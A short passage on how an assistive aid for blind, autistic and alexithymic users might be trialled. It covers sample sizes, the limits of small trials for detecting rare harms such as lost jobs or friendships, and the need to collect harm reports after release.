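Blind users, autistic users and people with alexithymia would need separate trials because their goals differ. Each trial would need about 34 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two of the months. That is too few to rule out uncommon harm. Even if none of the 34 lost a job or a friendship by acting on the aid's output, the true rate could still be as high as about 8%. Developers would therefore have to keep collecting reports of such losses after release, including from people who had stopped using the aid.
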